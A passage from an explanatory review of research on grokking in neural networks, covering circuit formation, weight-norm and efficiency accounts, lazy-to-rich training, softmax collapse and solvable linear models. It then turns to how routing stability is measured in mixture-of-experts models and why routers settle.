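During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from using memorised answers on its training examples to using the circuit. Test loss stays high because the memorised part still adds noise to the scores on unseen pairs. Removing this noise by hand already improves accuracy at this stage. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorised part, slowly at first, and test loss falls. A run without weight decay never formed the circuit, and its excluded loss did not rise. Memorisation ended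 at about epoch 1,400 for all five seeds, but the timing of the later phases varied.

A replication with 29 grokked seeds in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) supports this order of events. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before grokking, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before grokking.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* makes the stronger claim that the algorithm exists before grokking, which only "sharpens" it. The researchers read the angles of the waves out of trained networks and built idealised networks from them. One set of networks, trained with so many wrong labels that they could not generalise, had an accuracy of 0.40%, while their idealised versions reached 95.8%. Networks that had only just fitted their training data also yielded idealised versions with substantial accuracy.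 However, the researchers supplied the clean waves in the idealised networks, so the result shows that usable angles are present early, but not that a working algorithm is.

Restricted and excluded loss are also hard to compute during training, because the key frequencies differ between seeds and nobody knows which ones to keep or delete until training is over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues suggest instead computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves.

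Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the share of the variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on a + b, a method that doesn't require choosing frequencies. Over a fixed stretch of training in 20 runs on addition modulo 31, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, while training loss varied by less than 8%. For comparison, even an optimal network of a closely related type would reach a share of only 0.4. They used an unusual training rule that keeps the size of each step fixed however small the gradient, so networks under ordinary training may behave differently.

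### Fewer neurons

The Fourier account applies to one family of tasks, but other researchers describe grokking in terms that could apply to any network. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) counted the neurons that determine a network's predictions. Their task was sparse parity, in which the input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. To measure how many neurons mattered at a given point in training, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights and found the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the full network.

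That number fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, and it ended at 6 or 8 in all five runs. Eight neurons are enough if each detects one of the eight possible patterns of three values, and Merrill and colleagues also found a solution with six. The neurons in the final group had weights of about the same size as the others until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew quickly and the others' shrank. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork, which fits the training examples but generalises poorly, and a sparse one, which generalises.

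The dense subnetwork does more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition. Its test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, much like the 20% plateau in Manir and Rupa's baseline run. On division, where the order of the numbers matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

A network can use few frequencies but many neurons. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards exactly zero, their networks never grokked. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did produce grokking for all three seeds at rates of 20% and 50%. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier algorithm must be spread over many neurons, so a penalty that favours few neurons hinders it.

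*Grokking Can Be Steered* tests the role of sparsity more directly, on modular addition. Equalising the size of the learning signal across neurons spread the circuit over more of them. Test accuracy was about two percentage points lower, and training loss was almost the same. Making the same change after grokking redistributed the circuit's outgoing weights without changing test accuracy. The usual learning rules therefore often seem to produce a small group of dominant neurons, but modular addition does not require one.

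### Simpler weights

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how much information the whole network contains. A network that memorises has to store every training answer, whereas a rule takes up the same space however many examples it covers. For 20% of the pairs modulo 113, memorising means storing about 2,550 answers at 6.8 bits each, or some 17,000 bits.

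DeMoss and colleagues estimated a network's complexity from the size of its compressed file. Raw weights hardly compress, because much of their detail is noise from the random starting point and from training. The researchers therefore rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, searching for the version that compressed best without changing the training loss by more than a set amount.

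On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, complexity rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks generally stayed complex and did not generalise. The pattern is visible only with good compression. If the raw weights are compressed directly, measured complexity hardly changes during training. With rounding alone, the rise and fall does not appear on addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay.

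This measure differs from the overall size of the weights, which Nanda and colleagues tracked. DeMoss and colleagues argue that small weights need not be simple, since a small number can still store information in its later digits. They also connect complexity to a mathematical upper limit on test error, but for these networks the limit was too loose to guarantee anything. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar earlier account. It suggests that training finds a complex solution first because complex solutions are easier to reach from a typical starting point, though it does not claim this is the only route to grokking.

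In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for simplification in a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced the activity of one attention head with its activity on a different equation and measured how far the scores moved towards the other equation's answer. At step 1,000, influential heads were scattered through all the layers. By step 100,000, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and skipping the heads in the middle 16 had almost no effect on accuracy.

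They also estimated complexity from patterns in the weights. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value, cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and gave lower scores to blocks that short computer programs often produce. The total score fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor would not change the groups, so it cannot explain the fall.

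To explain the change, Zhang, Shen and colleagues built a simplified model that also generalises late. Its objective contains an explicit penalty on the number of active connections, so the sudden simplification follows from its design. They say the model does not prove anything about how ordinary training works.

### Where the accounts disagree

In all these accounts the network ends up simpler in some respect, but they differ on how this happens. Nanda and colleagues describe a circuit that grows gradually, followed by the removal of memorised parts. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, the neurons that eventually dominate are largely inactive until shortly before test accuracy rises. Zhang, Shen and colleagues reject gradual acquisition and describe a jump to a new organisation. Their detailed analysis compares only four checkpoints, each ten times later than the last, so it cannot distinguish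 a jump from steady growth between checkpoints. The finer measurements on modular addition favour gradual growth, though Merrill and colleagues' result may reflect a real difference between tasks.

Studies also differ on when the simplification happens, and the timing seems to vary between parts of the network. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tracked how many directions each weight matrix uses. The matrices of the feed-forward network and the output layer were halfway through narrowing to fewer directions roughly 700 to 1,000 steps before grokking, and the embedding reached that point at about the same time as grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* instead finds that the embedding simplifies at least 10,000 steps after the accuracy jump. The two studies use different measures and set-ups, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a change that comes 10,000 steps after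 generalisation cannot have caused it. Narrowing is also not sufficient for generalisation. Runs that never generalised narrowed slowly too, though they ended two to nine times wider than the grokked ones.

### Tasks with no known algorithm

Restricted and excluded loss can be applied to another task if its rule is known. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies them to a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. Knowing the pattern in advance made it possible to separate the part of the output that follows the checkerboard from the rest.

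Nobody has such a pattern for most of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that finding a Fourier circuit for modular addition does not imply that the same model has an equally clean circuit for language or reasoning.

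Nanda and colleagues also trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers. Its overall loss fell in a series of small bumps, which matched sudden improvements on individual digits of the answer. A smooth average loss in a larger model could hide many such changes, although this experiment does not show that it does.

Some measures, such as compressed size and the number of active neurons, can be used without knowing the algorithm the network learns. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes others that reveal hidden progress in several settings without any analysis of the task, although according to the paper they are harder to interpret than measures based on a known algorithm. Expert routing can also be measured without knowing the algorithm, but a change in which experts process a token does not show what those experts have learned to compute.

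## Why does generalisation come so long after memorisation?

Once a network fits its training set, the training loss is close to zero and its gradient is small. Explaining grokking means identifying what still changes the weights after that point and why the change takes so long. The main candidates are weight decay, a late change in the network's features, and rounding errors in the loss. Several researchers have also built models simple enough for them to calculate the delay or prove that it occurs.

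### The time needed to shrink the weights

One explanation is that memorising takes larger weights than the rule does, and that weight decay needs time to shrink them. The usual measure of their overall size is the norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. If the gradient is zero, each training step multiplies the norm by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The number of steps it takes to fall from A to B is then

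t ≈ ln(A/B) / (ηλ)

If η = 0.001, λ = 1 and the norm must fall to a third of its initial value, this gives ln 3 / 0.001, or about 1,100 steps. Halving the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the time. The size of the fall matters less because the time grows with its logarithm, so a ninefold fall takes only twice as long as a threefold one.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a law of this form in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and test it in 293 training runs. In one experiment they trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs in the training set, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In a typical run the squared norm fell from about 3,900 at memorisation to about 300 after grokking, so the norm fell by a factor of 3.6. Decay alone would take about 1,280 steps to shrink the norm that much. The average delay over ten seeds was 1,000 steps, perhaps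 shorter because test accuracy can pass 99% before the norm reaches its final value.

The law also holds fairly well when the weight decay changes. The table shows averages over ten seeds per setting. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula above to the measured norms.

| Weight decay | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm after grokking | Steps for this fall under decay alone | Step at which test accuracy passed 99% |
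|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,100 | 2,100 |

The last column gives steps from the start of training, so it includes the time to fit the training set, usually 800 steps in the first experiment. At a weight decay of 0.01 or less, no run grokked within 15,000 steps, as expected if the formula is right, since a similar fall would take over 100,000 steps. At a weight decay of 2.0, only three of ten runs generalised, and at 5.0 none did.

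Truong and colleagues' conclusion that the AdamW optimiser speeds up the shrinking of the squared norm by about 40% is doubtful. They found that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per step and compared this with ηλ, which is 0.1%. But if decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, the squared norm shrinks by about 0.2%. The measured rate was therefore slower than decay alone would produce, as one would expect if the gradient kept rebuilding the weights that the network was using.

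The law does worse in other tests. Cutting the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make grokking take 20 times as long, but the number of steps rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350. A larger fall in the norm could explain this only if the ratio rose from about 4 to over 1,000. For multiplication modulo 97, the formula gives a delay of about 2,050 steps, even with the shrinkage rate fitted to those runs, but the measured delay was 3,320. For multiplication modulo 53, the formula gives about the same delay, but the measured delay was 4,280.

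The delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer is harder to explain with the formula. The transformer trained with the same learning rate and weight decay, but it grokked about 8,600 steps after it finished memorising. Weight decay alone would take that long only if the norm fell by a factor of more than 5,000. One likely reason for the longer delay is the smaller training set, which had 30% of the pairs instead of 50%. The formula has no term for the amount of data, so the amount can affect the predicted delay only by changing the two norms.

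A falling norm may also be a result of generalisation rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the correlation between norm and grokking is widely observed but that the causal link is unclear. An experiment to settle the question would have to keep the norm the same in two sets of runs and vary something else.

### Circuit efficiency

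The norm account assumes that the general solution needs smaller weights, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so even when every training answer is right, training can lower the loss further by raising the scores of the right answers. This takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm. When a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, training can lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

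This produces grokking only if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one and forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which the two circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only their strengths. When both conditions held, test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss.

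The theory's most testable idea is that the amount of data determines whether memorising or the rule needs the smaller norm. Memorising takes more information as the training set grows, and a rule does not. Varma and colleagues argue that the same is true of the norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing the same scores takes 0.5 units of squared norm per example by memorising and 800 units in total by the rule. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 500 units. With 3,000, it needs 1,500, so the rule needs less. The two are equal at 1,600 examples, a point Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

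They tested four predictions, mainly with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113.

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and these needed a larger norm for the same scores as the training set grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit did not. There was wide variation between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.
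- **Ungrokking.** A network that had already generalised should return to memorisation if training continues on a small enough subset of the data. It did so, and final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero as the subset got smaller. Nine other tasks gave similar results.
- **No effect of weight-decay strength on that boundary.** Stronger decay penalises both circuits, so it should not change which one is cheaper. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
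- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly did this, and one of them ended at 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. The theory predicted in advance that a network can lose a rule when some of the examples it already gets right are removed from the training set, which few people would expect. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allows it but does not require it. Some runs also stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the others would have done the same with more training.

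They also acknowledge that the account depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends slightly towards efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why networks can still grok without weight decay, but more slowly.

Efficiency explains which circuit prevails in the end, but the length of the delay depends largely on how slowly the generalising circuit forms, and the theory assumes this slowness without explaining it. Varma and colleagues list its cause as an open question, along with why the time to grok rises so steeply as the training set shrinks.

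### Features that change late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, with 90% of the pairs in the training set, squared error as the loss and no weight decay. Test loss fell long after training loss even though the weight norm rose, so shrinking weights cannot explain the grokking in that run.

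Their explanation starts from how a network's output changes when its weights move only slightly from their starting values w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) depends on the input but stays fixed during training. It acts as a set of features, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes. This is called lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns better ones.

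They illustrate this with a task in which the answer is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. With D input dimensions, a model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, whereas a network that learns features needs on the order of D. If D is 100, that is about 10,000 examples against about 100. With a training set between those sizes, the network can generalise only after its features change. In their runs, test loss first rose because the network was using its initial features to fit a linear function that was wrong for the task. The loss began to fall after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, as the weights lined up with the right direction.

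The theory predicts that changing how lazy the training is should change the delay. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny weight changes can fit the training data, so the features hardly change. Raising α made the delay longer, and lowering it far enough removed the delay. This held for the squared-direction task, for the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and for Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, where the delay disappeared at α = 0.15.

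In another experiment they kept α fixed and changed the labels. They ranked possible sets of labels by how easily the network's initial features could fit them. The network generalised at once on the easiest set, grokked on the 70th, and did not generalise on the 100th.

These are interventions, so they give stronger evidence about causes than a correlation with the norm does. They also suggest why earlier studies linked grokking to large initial weights. Larger initial weights make training lazier, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, changing the output scale had the same effect without changing the weights.

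Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict how many steps the change to rich training takes or how much data it needs. It also does little to explain which new features the network learns. On modular addition they are waves, but the lazy-to-rich account would be equally consistent with any other features that fit the task.

A network may be able to generalise without discarding what it memorised. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarises a study of a task with some deliberately wrong training labels. The network fitted all of them very early, while its test accuracy was near chance. Later it became nearly optimal on clean test data but still gave the wrong answers it had memorised. Better features had formed alongside the memorised errors.

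### When rounding stops the training

Weight decay may not be strictly necessary for grokking, but many networks fail to grok without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) traces this failure to rounding errors in the softmax, which adds up the exponentials of the scores. Without weight decay, training keeps lowering the loss by making the scores more extreme, until the exponentials differ too much in size for the computer to add them accurately.

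Suppose the right answer's score is 17 points higher than every other answer's. Each of the other exponentials is then e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the right answer's. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the right answer is therefore 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient no longer pushes the right answer's score up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Once it has happened on most of the training set, learning largely stops, even if the network has only memorised.

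They tested two fixes. One was to calculate the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, so the same error appears only at a lead of about 37 points. Collapse came later and test performance improved further before it did. The other fix, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function s that changes much more gently:

StableMax(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) / Σⱼ s(xⱼ)

For large positive scores, s grows roughly in proportion to the score, and for negative scores it approaches zero slowly. The terms in the sum therefore stay close enough in size to add accurately. With StableMax, networks grokked on common test tasks without any regularisation.

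This suggests that weight decay may also keep the scores small enough for training to continue, and it weakens any account in which weight decay alone favours the general solution. But softmax collapse explains why generalisation sometimes never occurs, and explains much less about the delay when it does occur. It also cannot apply to Kumar and colleagues' runs with squared error, which does not use a softmax.

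### Models simple enough to solve

Several of these processes may happen at once in a large network, but linear models let researchers study one at a time. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. They say that earlier theories left part of the argument unproved. One, for example, showed that a model fits its training data quickly and then slowly reduces the norm of its weights, but did not show that the early solution generalises badly and the later one well.

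A model with two weights shows how the delay arises. Suppose the right output is always 0, both weights start at 2, and the only training input is (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, the gradient and the decay together shrink the first weight by about 10% per step. After 50 steps it is about 0.01, and the model fits the training data almost perfectly. The second weight has no effect on the training output, so only decay acts on it, shrinking it by 0.1% per step. After the same 50 steps it is still 1.9, so the model outputs 1.9 instead of 0 on the test input (0, 1). The second weight needs about 5,300 steps to reach 0.01. If it had started at 0.02, it would have needed about 700.

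In this example, the formula for shrinking under decay is almost exact because the training loss doesn't counteract the decay of the second weight. Xu and colleagues prove the general version for any rule that a linear model can represent with the given features. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is above a small value ε, and t₂ the first step at which the error on new data falls below a larger value c. With enough examples and features, a small enough weight decay makes the delay t₂ − t₁ as long as desired, and the error on new data still ends up below ε. In experiments with a small non-linear network, the delay depended on the training settings in a similar way.

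Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that groks without weight decay. Each input has one useful feature, equal to the label (1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The model's output is

f = u · v · x₁ + w · z

where x₁ is the useful feature, z holds the nuisance features, and u, v and w are learned weights. In a limited training set, the noise happens to correlate with the labels, and the model quickly uses these correlations to fit them. The useful feature takes longer. Its signal is weak, and the gradient on u is proportional to v and the other way round, so if both start small they grow slowly at first. The time needed is proportional to 1/ε, so a signal ten times weaker takes ten times as long.

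In this model weight decay is more likely to prevent generalisation than to cause it. The contribution of the useful feature to the output should reach 1, but with weight decay it stops at

1 − λ/(εq)

or at 0 if this is negative. Here q is roughly the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit. In one experiment with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, q was about 0.1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the formula gives 0, and the model did not grok. With ε = 0.1, it gives 0.9, and the model grokked at every weight decay tested.

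The amount of data also matters. If there are more nuisance features than examples, the model can fit every label using noise alone, leaving nothing to drive learning of the useful feature, and test accuracy ends at chance. If the numbers of nuisance features and examples are nearly equal, the nuisance weights settle slowly, so test accuracy can stay low for some time after the model has learned the useful feature.

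*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) finds another source of delay, in a linear classifier without weight decay. The delay comes from the bias, a constant added to the output, which ends up depending mainly on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If more of these come from one class, the bias first moves away from the right value. The other weights eventually grow large enough to make this error unimportant, but they grow only logarithmically. This may be a special case, because according to Leon, related work by Das and colleagues found that such a delay does not usually appear on ordinary test data, only when many test examples lie close to the boundary.

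None of these models includes the discovery of features. Xu and colleagues fix the features in advance, and Gning and Dohmatob supply the useful one ready-made, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build its waves itself. The proofs therefore show that a long delay can occur without feature discovery, but not how long discovery takes.

### Which explanations are compatible

The norm and efficiency accounts complement each other. Efficiency explains why weight decay favours the general solution, and the norm account's formula for shrinking weights estimates how long the memorised part takes to fade. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, this fading would explain some of the cleanup phase, but most of the delay came earlier, while the circuit was forming. The lazy-to-rich account could explain why the circuit formed slowly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may also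 help push a network out of lazy training, in which case it would contribute to both circuit formation and cleanup.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. Varma and colleagues accept that large initial weights can cause it on tasks such as image recognition, but expect a different cause on modular arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on modular addition by changing the output scale, which suggests that lazy training matters there too. Softmax collapse is compatible with both views because it affects whether learning continues, not which solution learning favours.

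None of these accounts can explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues' network grokked as its norm rose, so grokking does not always require a falling norm. Truong and colleagues' proof that the norm must be higher at memorisation than after grokking covers only training with weight decay. Ridge regression groks with fixed features, so grokking does not always require features to change either. Leon suggests that the existing explanations may describe the same process at different levels. That is plausible for weight norm, efficiency and circuits, but less so for the linear models, where Gning and Dohmatob show that different mechanisms can produce very similar curves.

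These differences matter for expert routing because a router chooses experts using the same internal vectors that carry the network's features. If generalisation is late because those features change late, routing may well change with them. If the features are already in place and only the weights left over from memorisation have to shrink, routing could settle long before test accuracy rises.

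## How is routing stability measured, and when do routers settle?

A claim that routing has settled or become more orderly can refer to at least four different quantities. These can change independently, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

| Quantity | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Routing stability | One token at two points in training | Does the token keep its top expert? |
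| Pathway distance | Two inputs at one point in training | Do they pass through similar sequences of experts? |
| Pathway consistency | Consecutive layers, for one input | Are the input's weighted expert choices similar from layer to layer? |
| Evenness of load | All the experts in a layer | Do they process similar numbers of tokens? |

Routing stability between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network, is

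stability(t, t′) = (1/N) Σ 1[eₙ(t) = eₙ(t′)]

where the sum covers N tokens, eₙ(t) is the top expert of token n at checkpoint t, and 1[…] is 1 if the two experts are the same and 0 if they differ. If the model has several mixture-of-experts layers, the result is usually an average over them.

The usual measure of evenness is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens whose top expert is i. Entropy is 0 if one expert gets every token and ln E if all E experts get equal shares. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of experts in use.

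### Six tokens and four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and researchers follow six tokens between two checkpoints.

| Token | Top expert at checkpoint 1 | Top expert at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 4 |

Tokens B and C have swapped experts, so four of the six tokens have kept theirs and stability is 67%. The load is the same at both checkpoints, with the experts processing 2, 2, 1 and 1 tokens, which is as even as six tokens allow. Entropy therefore stays at 1.33, which corresponds to about 3.8 effective experts.

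The average pathway distance has not changed either. With a single layer, the distance between two tokens is 0 if they share an expert and 1 if they do not. At each checkpoint, 13 of the 15 pairs have different experts, although not the same 13.

If experts 1 and 2 had instead exchanged all their tokens, stability would have fallen to 33%, but every pair of tokens that shared an expert before would still share one. Stability can therefore be low even when the tokens are grouped exactly as before.

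Suppose the router instead sends all six tokens to expert 1 at both checkpoints. Stability is 100%, but entropy is 0 and the other three experts receive no tokens. High stability is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of load, or in comparison with the agreement expected by chance, Σ fᵢ(t) fᵢ(t′). Chance agreement is 28% in the table above and 100% for this collapsed router.

In practice, routing can collapse onto a small set of experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) describes a model with 512 experts that uses 26 of them for each token. With only a penalty on large router scores, the effective number of experts was 28, so nearly all tokens must have used nearly the same set. The model's results stayed close to a dense baseline's, so its loss gave little sign of the collapse.

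### Choices that change the result

Entropy can be computed from token counts, as above, or from the router's softmax values. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) uses the softmax values over all experts, before top-k selection. The two methods can give very different results. If every token has softmax values of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the entropy of the averages corresponds to 3.99 effective experts. If the router selects only the top expert for each token, expert 1 processes every token, and the count-based method gives 1 effective expert.

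*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of load called expert utilisation, Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E). It is 0.83 for the six tokens in the table and 0.25 for the collapsed router.

Stability also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If a new random 5% of tokens changed experts in each interval, stability would be 95% every time, but only about 60% of tokens would have kept the same expert throughout ten intervals. Jha and colleagues therefore compare stability only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing.

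Many studies avoid the choice of interval by comparing each checkpoint with the final one. Muennighoff and colleagues call this router saturation:

saturation(t) = (1/N) Σ |Sₙ(t) ∩ Sₙ(T)| / k

Here Sₙ(t) is the set of k experts chosen for token n at checkpoint t, T is the final checkpoint, and the vertical bars count the experts that appear in both sets. Saturation always reaches 100% at the end of a run, however unstable the routing is, so the useful information is how early it rises. It cannot be used to detect generalisation during training, because computing it requires the final checkpoint.

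*ReMoE* (2024) measures flip rate, the share of all on/off expert choices that change in a single training update. In the toy case, two tokens move, and each move turns one expert off and another on, so 4 of the 24 choices change and the flip rate is 17%. With 64 experts, the same two moves would give about 1%. Flip rates are therefore hard to compare between models with different numbers of experts.

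### When routers settle

Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE's top-8 expert choices during training with its final ones. At the first checkpoint they examined, after 5,000 steps, up to about 60% of the choices already matched, compared with 12.5% expected from random routing. By 40% of the way through training, up to about 80% matched. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

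"Early" here means early relative to a very long run. Muennighoff and colleagues place the first checkpoint at 1% of training, although its 20 billion tokens are closer to 0.4% of the 5.1 trillion total. That is still more than 12 times the total number of tokens used to train the smallest models in Jha and colleagues' study.

Other language models show a similar pattern. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports that saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the middle of training. *Grouter* (2026) compares neighbouring checkpoints and finds large changes early in training, then a steady state. In Falke and colleagues' small models, trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, expert utilisation levelled off after 25–30% of training, as did the extent to which each expert's tokens came from a single language.

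Results differ on whether a token's top expert settles before the rest of the chosen set. In OLMoE, the top expert settled more slowly than the set of eight, which is possible because experts can change rank within the set. *FLAME-MoE* reports the opposite, with higher saturation for smaller sets. Both models use eight experts per token, so that number does not explain the difference.

Routing looks much less settled in an older paper, *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which recorded the last step at which each token's expert differed from its final one. In the model examined, 40.9% of tokens had not settled after 20% of training, 29.1% had not settled by halfway, and 15.4% were still changing after 80%. The test is strict because a token that leaves its expert just once, late in training, counts as unsettled until then. A model could therefore do badly on it even if its routing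 changed little between neighbouring checkpoints.

Routing stability also depends on the router's design. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found that saturation rose noticeably faster when the router scored experts with a normalised sigmoid, which converts each score separately before normalising, than with a softmax. In *ReMoE*, ordinary top-k routers with 16 or 32 experts had flip rates two to three times as high as those of a router that selects experts with the ReLU function.

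A falling learning rate can make any router look more settled, because smaller updates move fewer tokens to different experts. This may explain part of the late rise in stability that many studies report. It cannot explain the early rise in Jha and colleagues' models, which came within the first few hundred steps, while the learning rate was still increasing.

Experts can keep learning while routing is stable. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons inside the experts by how much they contribute to the layer's output. During pre-training, the main phase of training on text, these rankings kept changing between checkpoints even when the ranking of whole experts was comparatively stable. The median correlation between neuron rankings at neighbouring checkpoints was 0.84–0.94 in pre-training and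 above 0.99 in later fine-tuning. If generalisation depends on changes inside the experts, it could occur without any visible change in routing.

### Why routers might freeze

One theory is that routers freeze because their scores grow too large. In *Why Routers Freeze*, Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara analyse networks with a fixed number of experts as their width tends to infinity. Under the standard scaling of initial weights and learning rates, the router's scores diverge after a single step of feature learning. The softmax then puts almost all its weight on one expert, and the router's gradient vanishes.

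With two experts, a small change in the leading expert's score changes its softmax value p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.000045 when one expert leads by 10 points, so the same training signal then changes the router's output about 5,500 times less.

Dhir and colleagues derive a different scaling that keeps the scores under control, but with this scaling, experts that all run for every token remain statistically identical and do not specialise. Top-k selection breaks this symmetry because, in a network of finite width, small random differences determine which experts the router picks. The seed may therefore partly determine which tokens go to which expert. Gopinath and colleagues saw something similar in small English–German models trained on both languages from the start, where specialisation was concentrated in one language and the choice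 of language depended on the seed.

A token can change experts even when the router's weights are frozen, because the router scores a vector that the earlier layers produce, and that vector can still change. This might help explain why *Grouter* and other studies find that routing changes so much early in training, when those vectors are changing quickly.

A second theory suggests that early routing choices reinforce themselves. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that when expert i processes a token with vector x, training changes both the router's weights for expert i and the expert's own input weights along the direction of x. If a higher score for that expert would have lowered the loss, the update raises its score for this token and similar ones. The router is then more likely to send similar tokens to the same expert, which gets more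 training on them.

Ahrac and colleagues found that, as predicted, tokens with higher router scores produced stronger responses inside the chosen expert in trained models. In OLMoE, this link was already present after 5,000 steps, when up to 60% of expert choices matched the final ones. The timing fits the idea that self-reinforcement helps routers settle, but does not prove it.

The load-balancing loss works against this process by adjusting the router's weights for every expert on every token, including experts that did not process it. In two otherwise similar models, the average similarity between different experts' router weights was 0.57–0.63 with this loss and 0.13–0.32 with a balancing method that sends no gradient to the router. (A similarity of 1 means two sets of weights point in the same direction.) More similar weights lead to smaller gaps between experts' scores, which could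 make it easier for a token's top expert to change.

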